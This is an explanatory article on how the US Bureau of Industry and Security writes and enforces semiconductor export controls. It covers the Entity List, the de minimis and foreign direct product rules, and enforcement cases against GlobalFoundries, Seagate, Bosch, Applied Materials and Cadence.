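# Enforcement of semiconductor export controls

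## How US chip export controls work and who enforces them

Semiconductor export controls are laws that restrict the sale of computer chips, and of the machines and software for making them, to foreign buyers. The United States has the most extensive controls and aims them mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. When BIS revised its chip controls in 2023, it said they were meant to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its armed forces.

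The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The EAR restrict sales mainly by requiring the seller to get a licence first, and seldom forbid them outright. For many restricted buyers, however, BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse the licence.

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act lets the agency regulate exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a single foreign country. It also authorises a list of foreign parties that threaten US security, and it allows BIS to change the rules without first asking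 for public comment, so a routine shipment can become illegal from one week to the next.

### From design to server

Most chips pass through several companies, often in several countries, before they are used. A designer such as Nvidia usually owns no factory, so it hires a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry builds many copies of the circuit, called dies, on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. An assembly and test company, or OSAT, then cuts the wafer apart, checks the dies and seals them into packages that a circuit board can hold. In most advanced AI chips, the package also contains high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory beside the processor. A server maker mounts the finished chips on boards and builds the boards into servers, which it sells to data centres.

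Each handover can be a controlled shipment, and the company shipping the goods often did not choose the recipient. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) to GlobalFoundries, a foundry company based in New York State, describes the usual arrangement. Once the wafers are finished, they belong to the foundry's customer, the designer. The customer names an OSAT, and the foundry ships the wafers directly to it. The foundry therefore has to know both the customer and the OSAT, because a restriction on either can make the shipment unlawful.

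Like manufacturers, freight forwarders, banks and data centre operators face enforcement risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. A bank, for example, breaks the rules if it finances goods it knows are being exported illegally.

### When a sale needs a licence

Under the EAR, exporters must establish five types of facts about a transaction. For chips, how the rules apply depends almost entirely on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what it will be used for.

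To classify an item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods by technical characteristics and gives each entry a code called an Export Control Classification Number. For example, 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. Goods that fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but are not on the list are designated EAR99. Most consumer products are EAR99, and most EAR99 products need no licence, though the International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department agency, warns that one may be required depending on the destination, recipient or use.

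To check the destination, the exporter looks up the reasons for control attached to the item's code, such as national security or anti-terrorism, on a table called the Commerce Country Chart. An "X" where the country's row meets the column for that reason means the sale needs a licence. If there is no "X", the item and the country do not by themselves require a licence, but BIS still requires the exporter to complete the remaining checks.

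Those checks include the recipient and the use. Sales to some buyers need a licence even when other buyers in the same country can get the same goods without one, and some uses, such as work on nuclear weapons or missiles, require a licence whoever the buyer is. For advanced AI chips, a seller also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Selling these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence, much as selling them to the parent in Beijing would.

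### The Entity List

BIS restricts particular recipients mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) traces the list to February 1997, when the concern was goods reaching programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A company can be listed without having broken a US export rule. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, chaired by Commerce, decides whom to add or remove.

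A listing applies whenever the listed party is the purchaser, intermediate consignee (such as a forwarding agent), final consignee or end user in a deal. Some entries cover only certain goods, but many cover "all items subject to the EAR", which BIS reads as including EAR99 goods. Licence exceptions, which let exporters make many ordinary sales without applying for a licence, are almost never available. US companies may still deal with a listed party if no item under the EAR is involved, although BIS treats any such dealing as a "red flag" that calls for care.

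Adding a company to the Entity List can create a licence requirement for chips that otherwise wouldn't need one. In February 2020, a GlobalFoundries customer first named SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company, as its OSAT. GlobalFoundries could then have sent the customer's wafers there without a licence, as it could to most companies in China. Some of the wafers were EAR99, and the rest fell under a code that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, which doesn't require a licence for China. On 22 December 2020, the US government put SJ Semiconductor on the Entity List. Every later shipment needed a licence, even though the chips, the customer and the destination stayed the same. Between February 2021 and October 2022, GlobalFoundries sent SJ Semiconductor 74 shipments containing 5,697 wafers worth about $17.1 million.

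A second GlobalFoundries customer also used SJ Semiconductor, the Chinese OSAT. The foundry's software blocked those shipments as soon as the listing took effect, and GlobalFoundries later obtained a licence for them, valid from 30 August 2021. For more than a year, it lawfully supplied SJ Semiconductor for this customer while still making unlawful shipments there for the first. The software had missed the unlawful shipments because staff mistakenly entered the first customer, rather than SJ Semiconductor, as the party receiving the goods, so it never checked SJ Semiconductor's name. The approval also shows that a licence is sometimes obtainable despite the presumption of denial that is common for listed companies.

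US export controls can apply even when the goods do not cross a border. A Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts, worth about $2.85 million, to a Beijing factory company belonging to the Chinese foundry SMIC. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, all the parts were EAR99. The subsidiary knew who would use them but did not realise that US law could govern a sale between a distributor and a customer who were both in China. The law applied because the parts were subject to the EAR and the SMIC company was on the Entity List.

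### How the controls grew

BIS built the present system by restricting first named companies and later types of chip. On 16 May 2019 the government added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and some of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, and on 19 August it added 46 more affiliates. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* gives these dates in its case against Bosch, the German engineering group, which later sold sensors to Huawei without a licence. In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend the Huawei restrictions to many goods made outside the United States. That December the government added SMIC, China's largest foundry, and related companies including SJ Semiconductor to the list. It cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms and the armed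 forces share technology.

On 7 October 2022, BIS imposed controls on advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, including sales to buyers that are not on any list. It strengthened them on 17 October 2023. These item-based rules add to the company-based ones. The law firm Linklaters' *Due Diligence in China's Semiconductor Value Chain* notes that the GlobalFoundries case did not involve the 2022 and 2023 rules.

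Policy has been less steady since 2025. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS then suspended the rule, currently until 10 January 2027. The newest measure, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies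 that have US headquarters or a US parent.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS drafts regulations, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches, jobs that are often separated in other areas of law. Its Office of Export Enforcement employs the investigators, while its Office of Enforcement Analysis helps decide whether to license a proposed sale by assessing intelligence and public information about the parties. BIS does not always draft the regulations itself, however. When announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) described it as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

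When BIS believes a company has broken the rules, it can bring a civil case. It sends a charging letter that lists each alleged violation, and the company has 30 days to answer. The company may demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, whom the US Coast Guard supplied for the GlobalFoundries case. If the company does not answer the letter, the judge may take the allegations as true. GlobalFoundries, Exyte and Bosch all settled instead, and each admitted the conduct. The possible sanctions are a ban on taking part in exports, a ban on representing others before BIS, and a fine whose maximum rises with the value of the transaction.

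The Justice Department, not BIS, prosecutes criminal violations of export controls. Its National Security Division oversees these cases, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. The same conduct can lead to both a criminal inquiry and a BIS civil case. In the Bosch case, the Justice Department ran a criminal inquiry alongside the BIS civil case and then declined to prosecute. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that this was the division's first such decision under a disclosure policy that the department had revised in March 2026. Bosch still had to surrender about $3.6 million under its agreement with the Justice Department, and BIS agreed to count that sum towards its own civil penalty.

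Other agencies help investigate violations. BIS and the National Security Division jointly lead the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which targets hostile states' illegal acquisition of advanced semiconductors and other sensitive technologies. Its members include the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates smuggling and customs crime. The Defense Department's criminal investigators joined later, around the time the force added three metropolitan regions to its original twelve, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands*.

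BIS enforces these controls on a modest budget. Congress provided $54.7 million for its export enforcement in fiscal year 2024. For 2026, BIS (2025) requested about $158 million, which it planned to use to hire many more agents at home and more than double the number of its officers stationed abroad. An official speaking for BIS about the strike force said that, because resources are limited, opening one investigation means deciding not to open another.

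### Violations, diversion and lawful gaps

American chips can end up serving Chinese companies in three different ways, and the enforcement agencies can punish only some of them. Public debate tends to describe all three as "smuggling".

The basic violation is shipping an item without a required licence. Helping someone else do so is also a violation, and was the charge against Exyte. Civil liability does not require bad intent. The GlobalFoundries case arose from a typing mistake, and the Exyte case from a misunderstanding at its subsidiary. Some licence requirements do depend on what the seller knew, including the Huawei rule applied in the Bosch case and the new rule on data centres. But the EAR defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller who ignores warning signs can still be liable.

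Diversion is the movement of goods to a buyer or use other than the one declared or licensed. If a distributor orders servers for a data centre in Malaysia and then reexports them to Shenzhen without a licence, it has broken the law. The American seller may have done nothing illegal if its paperwork was honest and nothing about the order should have made it suspicious. The GlobalFoundries case was a violation without diversion. The wafers went where the customer had instructed, and SJ Semiconductor's name and address appeared in the address field of all 74 exports.

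Some trade defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it, and remote access has been the most important example. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips could rent time on them in a data centre in a third country, without any controlled item entering China. The November 2026 rule is meant to end this for large users. It applies to rentals above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It does not cover "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Data centres already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

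The legality of some past deals is disputed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the new rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". There is a similar dispute over direct sales. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) described this as the end of a gap that may have lasted 18 months, but also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. If the licence requirement had lapsed, unlicensed sales in those months were legal; otherwise they were violations and BIS could bring cases over them.

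## When US law covers goods made or finished abroad

A product can need a US export licence even if no American company made, sold or shipped it. This depends on whether the product is "subject to the EAR", the term for goods, software and technology over which BIS has jurisdiction. BIS's *Part 734* defines the term. Many items that meet the definition need no licence. A foreign seller can generally supply items outside it to anyone, including a company on the Entity List, without asking BIS.

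Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods that are only passing through on their way between two other countries. An item abroad can become subject to the EAR by any of three routes:

- US origin: goods of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are.
- US content: a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of its value.
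- US technology: under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR because its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment, even if the item contains nothing American.

Either US content or US technology can bring a foreign-made good under US law, so a company that has ruled out US content still has to check for US technology. Bosch broke the rules for four years after an employee confused the two tests.

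### The US-content threshold

Lawyers call the content test the "de minimis" rule. For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR when controlled US content exceeds 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

Only "controlled" content counts, meaning parts that would need a licence if shipped to the destination on their own. Suppose a Japanese company sells a machine to China for $1 million. The machine contains $400,000 of US parts, but only $200,000 worth would need a licence for China. The controlled share is 20%, so the machine is not subject to the EAR by this route. If $300,000 worth of the parts needed a licence, the machine would be subject to the EAR.

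BIS has set the threshold at zero for some goods. A single US chip can bring certain foreign chipmaking machines under the EAR when they are bound for China. The threshold is also zero for some lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, if the buyer will use them for the most advanced chips. BIS makes an exception where the exporting country controls the same machines itself, as Japan has since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

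### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule applies to an item based on how it was made, regardless of what it contains. An item can qualify if it is the direct product of US technology or software that BIS has specified, such as a chip design drawn with US design software. It can also qualify if it comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment, so one machine can bring everything made or tested with it under the rule.

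The rule has several versions, each with its own list of technologies and its own destinations or buyers. The older national security version covers a finished item only if BIS controls that item on national security grounds. The version for Huawei has no such condition, so it applies to ordinary consumer parts. It covers the companies marked "footnote 1" in the Entity List.

BIS introduced the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule on 15 May 2020 and at first limited it to goods based on Huawei's own designs. The notice in the Federal Register (2020) gives the example of a foreign foundry that makes a chip to Huawei's design. If the foundry's essential equipment came from specified US technology, the chip was subject to the EAR. Huawei could still buy a chip that another company had designed, even one made on the same production line.

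Some commenters warned BIS that Huawei could still buy such goods, and BIS closed the gap three months later. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), in force from 17 August, dropped the requirement that the design be Huawei's. The rule then depended only on how the item was made and on Huawei's role in the deal.

| Condition | From 15 May 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
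|---|---|---|
| Production | Specified US technology or software, or a foreign plant or essential equipment derived from it, produced the item | Unchanged |
| Design | Huawei produced or developed the item, or the design behind it | None |
| Huawei's role | The seller knows that the item is going to Huawei | The seller knows that Huawei is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into, or help make or develop, something Huawei makes, buys or orders |

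The production condition covers factory equipment built by any company in any country, including a German or Japanese machine, if its maker relied on the specified US technology. The condition applies to unfinished wafers as well as finished ones, and it can bring chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan under US law. In reply to a commenter, BIS said that any equipment under the specified codes is "essential" if it plays a part in any stage of production. The EAR defines production to include stages from product engineering to testing and quality assurance.

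The condition about Huawei's role also covers indirect sales. A company that sells sensors to a camera maker may need a licence if it knows that the cameras are for Huawei phones. The seller has to know about Huawei's involvement but need not know the law. Seagate and Bosch both met the condition because they knew that Huawei was the customer, even though they misread the rule.

BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence, but decides case by case for items that can support only telecoms equipment below the 5G standard. It gave companies until 14 September 2020 to deliver goods already in production.

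### Seagate and the stages of production

Seagate, a US hard disk drive maker with plants in Asia, Northern Ireland and the United States, kept selling drives to Huawei after the August 2020 change. BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* lists 429 violations between 17 August 2020 and 29 September 2021, covering about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion.

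Seagate believed the rule did not cover its drives. On 14 September 2020 its chief financial officer told a conference, "I don't see any particular restriction for us". BIS sent the company a proposed charging letter in August 2022. According to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, Seagate responded in a filing to the US financial regulator that the drives were not subject to the EAR and that it had done nothing prohibited. In the same filing, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, Seagate said it "believes it has complied with all relevant export control laws and regulations".

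BIS said the disagreement arose because Seagate had examined only the last stage of its manufacturing, when the rule required it to examine the whole process. At earlier stages, its plants used equipment from two suppliers that met the production condition. One supplier's laser system only inspected the disks for pits, bumps and particles, but the EAR counts inspection as a stage of production. The other supplier's machines etched and deposited thin films for the recording heads. Both suppliers had built their machines using US technology classified under 3E991, a code on the rule's list. BIS therefore treated the machines as major components of Seagate's plants, and the drives needed a licence once Huawei was a party to the sale.

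Seagate's reading had little support in the text. BIS had published its statement about "any of the production stages" on 20 August 2020, more than three weeks before the finance chief spoke. The only two other companies able to make hard disk drives had both announced that they would stop supplying Huawei without a licence. In January 2021 the supplier of the etching and deposition machines notified Seagate that using them to produce, inspect or test a product for Huawei would trigger the licence requirement. Seagate continued to ship to Huawei for another eight months.

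Seagate also had a strong commercial reason to prefer its own reading. After its competitors stopped supplying Huawei, it was the company's only source of hard disk drives. According to an internal message, Seagate's sales of drives to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to $600 million in 2020. Seagate reduced one US customer's allocation so that it could supply China, and between January and September 2021 it approved temporary credit lines for Huawei totalling more than $1 billion. A long-term contract it signed in March 2021 made joint technical work subject to US Entity List rules "if applicable".

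Seagate settled for $300 million and admitted the conduct, so no judge ruled on its interpretation. In the BIS (2023) announcement, John Sonderman, the agency's director of export enforcement, said that companies selling to buyers covered by the rule must evaluate their entire manufacturing process to determine whether specified US technology or software was used to build the essential tools. In practice, a manufacturer has to know how its suppliers developed the machines in its factory.

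### Bosch and its German-made sensors

The Bosch case applied the rule to goods with a more distant connection to the United States, because none of the companies whose machines or chips brought Bosch's products under the EAR was American. Two German subsidiaries, Bosch Sensortec and ETAS, made 109 unlicensed sales to Huawei, worth about $72.4 million, between 16 September 2020 and 26 September 2024. Bosch Sensortec made 103 of them, worth $70.4 million, selling small sensors that detect motion, pressure and similar signals in phones, wearable devices and cars. ETAS sold software that secures the electronic control units in vehicles. All these products were classified as EAR99.

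BIS linked Bosch's sensors to US technology in two ways. Nine of the eleven sensor models contained tiny mechanical parts that Bosch made in Germany with epitaxy machines, which grow thin crystal layers on a wafer. The machines came from a non-US supplier but were direct products of specified US technology or software. The other two models contained a chip from a foreign contract manufacturer. BIS treated making that chip as part of making the sensor, so the manufacturer's equipment brought the sensor under the rule.

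The link was weakest for the software. ETAS tested every new release on microcontrollers (small processors) from another foreign company, and BIS counted those microcontrollers as a major component of the "plant" that produced the software. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "plant", but it follows from BIS's definitions, under which testing is a stage of production and test equipment can be a major component. Bosch's compliance staff had told ETAS several times that the rule applied only to physical goods.

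The sensor violations began with an email of 25 August 2020, in which a compliance employee in Germany told Bosch Sensortec's management that the company needed no licence if its products contained less than 25% US content and none of that content fell under the codes listed in the Huawei rule. The employee had mixed up the US-content threshold with the foreign direct product rule. A sensor with no US content would have passed this test and still needed a licence. An executive who performed the subsidiary's chief financial and operating functions accepted the advice and relied on it for years.

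Bosch Sensortec received many signs that the advice was wrong:

- In September 2020 an assembly and test company wrote to explain the rule. When Bosch Sensortec sent a general assurance in reply, the contractor answered that it did not address the new Huawei provisions, and warned that supplying Huawei with anything it had worked on might be unlawful. Purchasing staff took no further action.
- In the same month a Bosch compliance specialist in the United States asked every business unit about the equipment behind its Huawei products. The executive replied that the rule did not affect the sensors and that the team had no time to spare during the chip shortage. BIS believes that full answers would probably have exposed the problem.
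- In February 2021 the epitaxy supplier asked for a certificate that nobody would use its machines to make goods for Huawei. A compliance employee in Germany correctly advised the factory to sign only if it could ensure this. The executive sent the factory the old email instead, and the factory signed.
- In June 2023 a prospective chip supplier cited the rule and described the Seagate penalty. A compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy", and the managing director concluded that the supplier was unsuitable.

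BIS said the error persisted because Bosch had too few people and too little expertise. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of the period its US export control team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on the subject part-time. BIS concluded that the company's compliance staff could not accurately advise Bosch Sensortec on the August 2020 rule. Bosch had set up an internal block on Huawei orders, but staff in Germany, relying on the mistaken email, repeatedly released sensor orders from it.

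Bosch reported the violations itself and agreed to a $36.2 million penalty. David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, said in the BIS (2026) announcement that Bosch "had several opportunities to avoid these violations".

### Applied Materials and the is-informed letter

Seagate and Bosch disputed or misunderstood when a foreign product comes under US law, whereas Applied Materials, a California maker of chipmaking equipment, claimed that a US product was no longer a US product. The case concerned ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* reproduces the charging letter, which sets out the company's reasoning and BIS's answer at unusual length.

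BIS can require a single company to get a licence for specified goods or buyers by sending it an is-informed letter, without first writing a rule for everyone. It can do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military use in China. It can also use a letter to tell a company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials a letter requiring a licence to send SMIC certain items, including ion implanters. SMIC's addition to the Entity List took effect on 18 December, four days before the official notice appeared, and extended the requirement to every item subject to the EAR.

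Until then, Applied Materials had built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and exported them directly to customers. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some Chinese buyers, it began planning what it called a "dual-build" process. Its last unlicensed direct export to SMIC left Gloucester four days before the letter arrived. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea".

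Under the new process, once SMIC placed an order, Applied Materials partly built the modules in Gloucester and shipped them to its South Korean subsidiary with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary, with help from a local contractor, finished and tested the modules and sent them to SMIC. Some modules were only stored in South Korea and received no work there. SMIC then installed the equipment with an outer enclosure and a loading unit that came from Singapore and were not subject to the EAR. Applied Materials used this process only for SMIC and continued to supply every other customer from Gloucester.

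The company had also applied for licences to ship directly, but feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while it waited. It stood to lose between $112 million and $150 million a year in implanter sales. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it made 54 shipments through South Korea. BIS brought charges over these and two attempted shipments, worth about $126 million in all. One attempt was made in November 2020, before SMIC was on the Entity List, and BIS based that charge on the is-informed letter alone.

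### The "substantial transformation" argument

Applied Materials' trade compliance group reasoned that the finished implanters were South Korean goods outside the EAR. The argument had four steps, and BIS had an answer to each:

1. The company assumed that an item becomes foreign-made once work abroad has "substantially transformed" it. The test comes from customs law, where it determines which country an import comes from. BIS replied that the phrase appears nowhere in the EAR.
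2. The company judged that the work in South Korea passed this test. Its checklist gave great weight to the hours of labour there, and staff overrode an automatic block on shipments that met the checklist. BIS answered that labour costs have no bearing on whether an item is subject to the EAR because of its origin or location.
3. The company inferred that its implanters would be subject to the EAR only if they exceeded the US-content threshold or came under a foreign direct product rule. BIS agreed that these are the tests for foreign-made items but said that the company should never have reached them. The equipment was of US origin when it left Massachusetts and still of US origin when it left South Korea.
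4. The company concluded that its implanters met neither test. BIS answered on US content, though it called this part of its discussion "purely informative". US parts count towards the threshold only when someone incorporates them into a foreign item, and BIS saw no foreign item here. Workers in South Korea had added parts from the United States to partly built US modules.

A company could place a machine built largely from US parts below a 25% limit on US content, probably because only controlled content counts. Before September 2020, Applied Materials had sent SMIC most of its tools without needing a licence, so probably many of the parts did not count either. The case therefore depended on whether the machine was of US origin, because US-origin goods are subject to the EAR whatever share of their parts BIS controls.

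In place of the customs test, BIS offered a narrow statement that assembly and testing abroad do not make an item foreign-made if its production began in the United States and the later work involves "little or no" foreign-origin parts shipped from outside the United States. BIS also stressed that Applied Materials had begun production in response to SMIC's orders and had exported the parts solely to fill them.

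That settles the case of a company that does exactly what Applied Materials did, but leaves others uncertain. In *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff criticizes BIS for rejecting one standard without supplying another. The firm asks how much foreign content makes an item foreign, and whether it matters which parts are foreign. It also asks whether the result would have changed if the foreign parts had come straight from other countries, or if the parts from Gloucester had been general stock rather than meant for a particular machine. It points out that customs could treat a machine as South Korean while BIS treats the same machine as American.

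Lawyers also disagree about what BIS accused Applied Materials of. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) refers to evidence of "active evasion". ArentFox Schiff writes that BIS did not allege evasion. The order supports this reading, since it repeatedly attributes the violations to a misunderstanding. But it also quotes executives rushing to build a route for a single restricted customer, and notes that the company had applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, which shows that it knew how to ask BIS for permission.

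The company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, which BIS (2026) describes as the legal maximum and its second-highest penalty ever. Arnold & Porter reports that the Justice Department and the US financial regulator closed their inquiries without action. Because the company settled, as Seagate and Bosch did, no judge has ruled on BIS's interpretation.

### Whether the rules reach too far

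Companies objected to the breadth of the Huawei rule before BIS had brought any of these cases. In comments on the May 2020 version, some said that their production chains were too long and complex to trace. One contrasted the rule with the US-content test, under which BIS ignores small American inputs. A trade association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips made with production methods on the market by 2011, arguing that it mattered much less to security.

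BIS dropped the design condition, which made the rule much broader but simpler in one respect. Chips often combine the work of several designers, and suppliers no longer had to work out whether a design was Huawei's. BIS referred companies to the EAR's definition of "knowledge" and its own "Know Your Customer" guidance for how much they should check their supply chains. It refused to exempt older technology because it wanted to review every transaction with Huawei for security risks, as it already did for US-origin goods.

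BIS also argued that the narrower rule had been unfair to companies whose comparable goods were already subject to the EAR, because they needed a licence to sell to Huawei while a foreign competitor using the same US technology might not. This concern about competition does not justify applying US law to a German manufacturer's sale to a Chinese customer. BIS bases its case for that on the US technology used to build the machines. A foreign company that complies with the EAR must still meet its obligations under other countries' laws.

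The complaint that the rules are unclear is weaker for the Huawei rule than for the rules on US origin. Seagate's two competitors stopped selling to Huawei within weeks of the August 2020 change, and Bosch's assembly contractor explained the rule correctly 16 days after it took effect. Gathering the facts needed to apply the rule is harder. Bosch could not have learned from its own blueprints whether a foreign supplier had used specified US technology to develop an epitaxy machine. Its suppliers volunteered that information, but others may not. BIS has since published a model certificate that a supplier can sign to state that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain buyers or destinations. The certificate is optional, and BIS warns that companies should do other checks as well.

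The Applied Materials order gives much less guidance for a product that crosses several borders during assembly. A manufacturer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but under the regulations, companies may not rely on advisory opinions or official classifications as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR.

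## Which companies and affiliates are restricted

Once a seller knows that an item is subject to the EAR, it has to find out whether anyone in the deal is a restricted party. Most exporters rely on screening software, which compares the names on an order with government lists and holds the order if it finds a match. The US government publishes a combined file for this purpose, the Consolidated Screening List. The software can miss a restricted company that uses a name other than its listed one, or whose name is in a part of the order that the software does not read. It also cannot identify the owners of an unlisted company.

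What the Entity List requires depends on how the buyer is related to a listed party:

| Party to the deal | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company | SMIC | The seller needs a licence for the goods that the entry covers |
| An affiliate with its own entry | SJ Semiconductor | The same |
| A listed party under another name | "Central South CAD Center", an alias of a military university | The same, even if the alias is not on the list |
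| An affiliate without an entry | A separate subsidiary of a listed company | Ownership alone does not create a licence requirement during the suspension of the Affiliates Rule |

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which created the Affiliates Rule, describes the older standard that applies again while the rule is suspended. Under that standard, restrictions on a listed company also cover its branches in the same country, even those that trade under a different name, because a branch is legally part of the company. A subsidiary is usually a separate company, so the restrictions cover it only if BIS has given it its own entry.

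A listed company may keep receiving goods after the seller has recognised it and closed its account. Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, had procedures for cutting off customers when BIS listed them. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, gaps in Cadence's systems let three listed companies, Huawei, SMIC and Mikron, download software between September 2016 and December 2021. Cadence did not give them the keys needed to use most of the software, but BIS treated the downloads as unlicensed exports and brought one charge for each company.

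### SJ Semiconductor, a listed affiliate

The GlobalFoundries case shows how a seller can miss a company that has its own entry on the list. GlobalFoundries had been making wafers since April 2019 for a Chinese customer that BIS calls Company 1. Ten months before SJ Semiconductor was listed, Company 1 chose it as its assembly and test company, and GlobalFoundries identified no red flags. SJ Semiconductor is an SMIC affiliate, but it was listed by name, so GlobalFoundries could have discovered the restriction without researching its ownership.

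GlobalFoundries screened every export with Oracle trade-management software, which checked the "sold to" and "ship to" parties on each order. When wafers went directly to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, its procedures required staff to enter the OSAT as the "ship to" party. When staff set up Company 1's account, they entered Company 1 there instead, and SJ Semiconductor appeared only in the address field, which the software did not screen.

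The mistake was harmless until the listing, but afterwards it affected all 74 shipments for Company 1, worth about $17.1 million in total. The first, in February 2021, was worth $20,000, and the largest, in September 2022, was worth about $2.75 million. GlobalFoundries also filed inaccurate export data with the US government for each shipment, but BIS did not charge this separately.

GlobalFoundries had filled in the "ship to" entry correctly for Company 2, its other customer using SJ Semiconductor, and the software held the wafers until Company 2 obtained an export licence. GlobalFoundries applied for its own licence on 25 June 2021 and had it by 30 August, but the licence did not cover Company 1's wafers. GlobalFoundries made 61 of the 74 unlawful shipments, worth about $14.8 million, after that date. BIS (2024) noted that GlobalFoundries knew throughout the period that SJ Semiconductor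 was a restricted recipient.

BIS might have approved the Company 1 shipments if GlobalFoundries had applied for a license, since it approved similar trade with the same recipient. But BIS considers all the parties to a deal, and it might have been more concerned about Company 1 than Company 2. A GlobalFoundries spokesperson, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *GlobalFoundries Fined $500,000 After Disclosing Illegal Exports to Entity Listed Chinese Firm*, described the wafers as "legacy, mature node, products" and the shipments as accidental. The fine was small mainly because the company reported the violations itself.

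### Cadence and the military university

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in the Chinese city of Changsha, operates under China's Central Military Commission. BIS listed it on 18 February 2015 for using US processors to build the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believe support work on nuclear explosives. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had been selling since 2002 to a customer it recorded as "Central South CAD Center", which BIS concluded was NUDT under another name. Because the recorded name was different, a screening program would have missed the customer even if it read every field correctly.

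BIS counted 56 unlicensed sales, loans and attempted exports to CSCC between September 2015 and September 2020, worth $45.3 million. Ten hardware sales made up nearly half of the value, and the rest was software, design technology and loaned equipment. All the items were EAR99 or under codes that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, so an ordinary Chinese chip designer could generally have bought them without a licence.

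BIS did not add the name CSCC to the university's entry until 28 June 2022, almost two years after Cadence had stopped selling to it. The sales were unlawful anyway because CSCC and the university were the same party. BIS charged Cadence with having "reason to know" this, and Cadence's own records contained a good deal of evidence:

- The customer's recorded address, 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, did not exist. There was a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus.
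- In 2016 a sales representative requested invitations to a training event in Israel for several people "from CSCC". The subsidiary wrote letters that referred to them as university personnel, as it had for an earlier event in France.
- In May 2020 engineers supervised the installation of equipment at the university's north gate. One technician described a customer site as a "military based campus".
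- In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding nothing about CSCC in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence had never obtained financial information from the customer. It exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC after this discussion.

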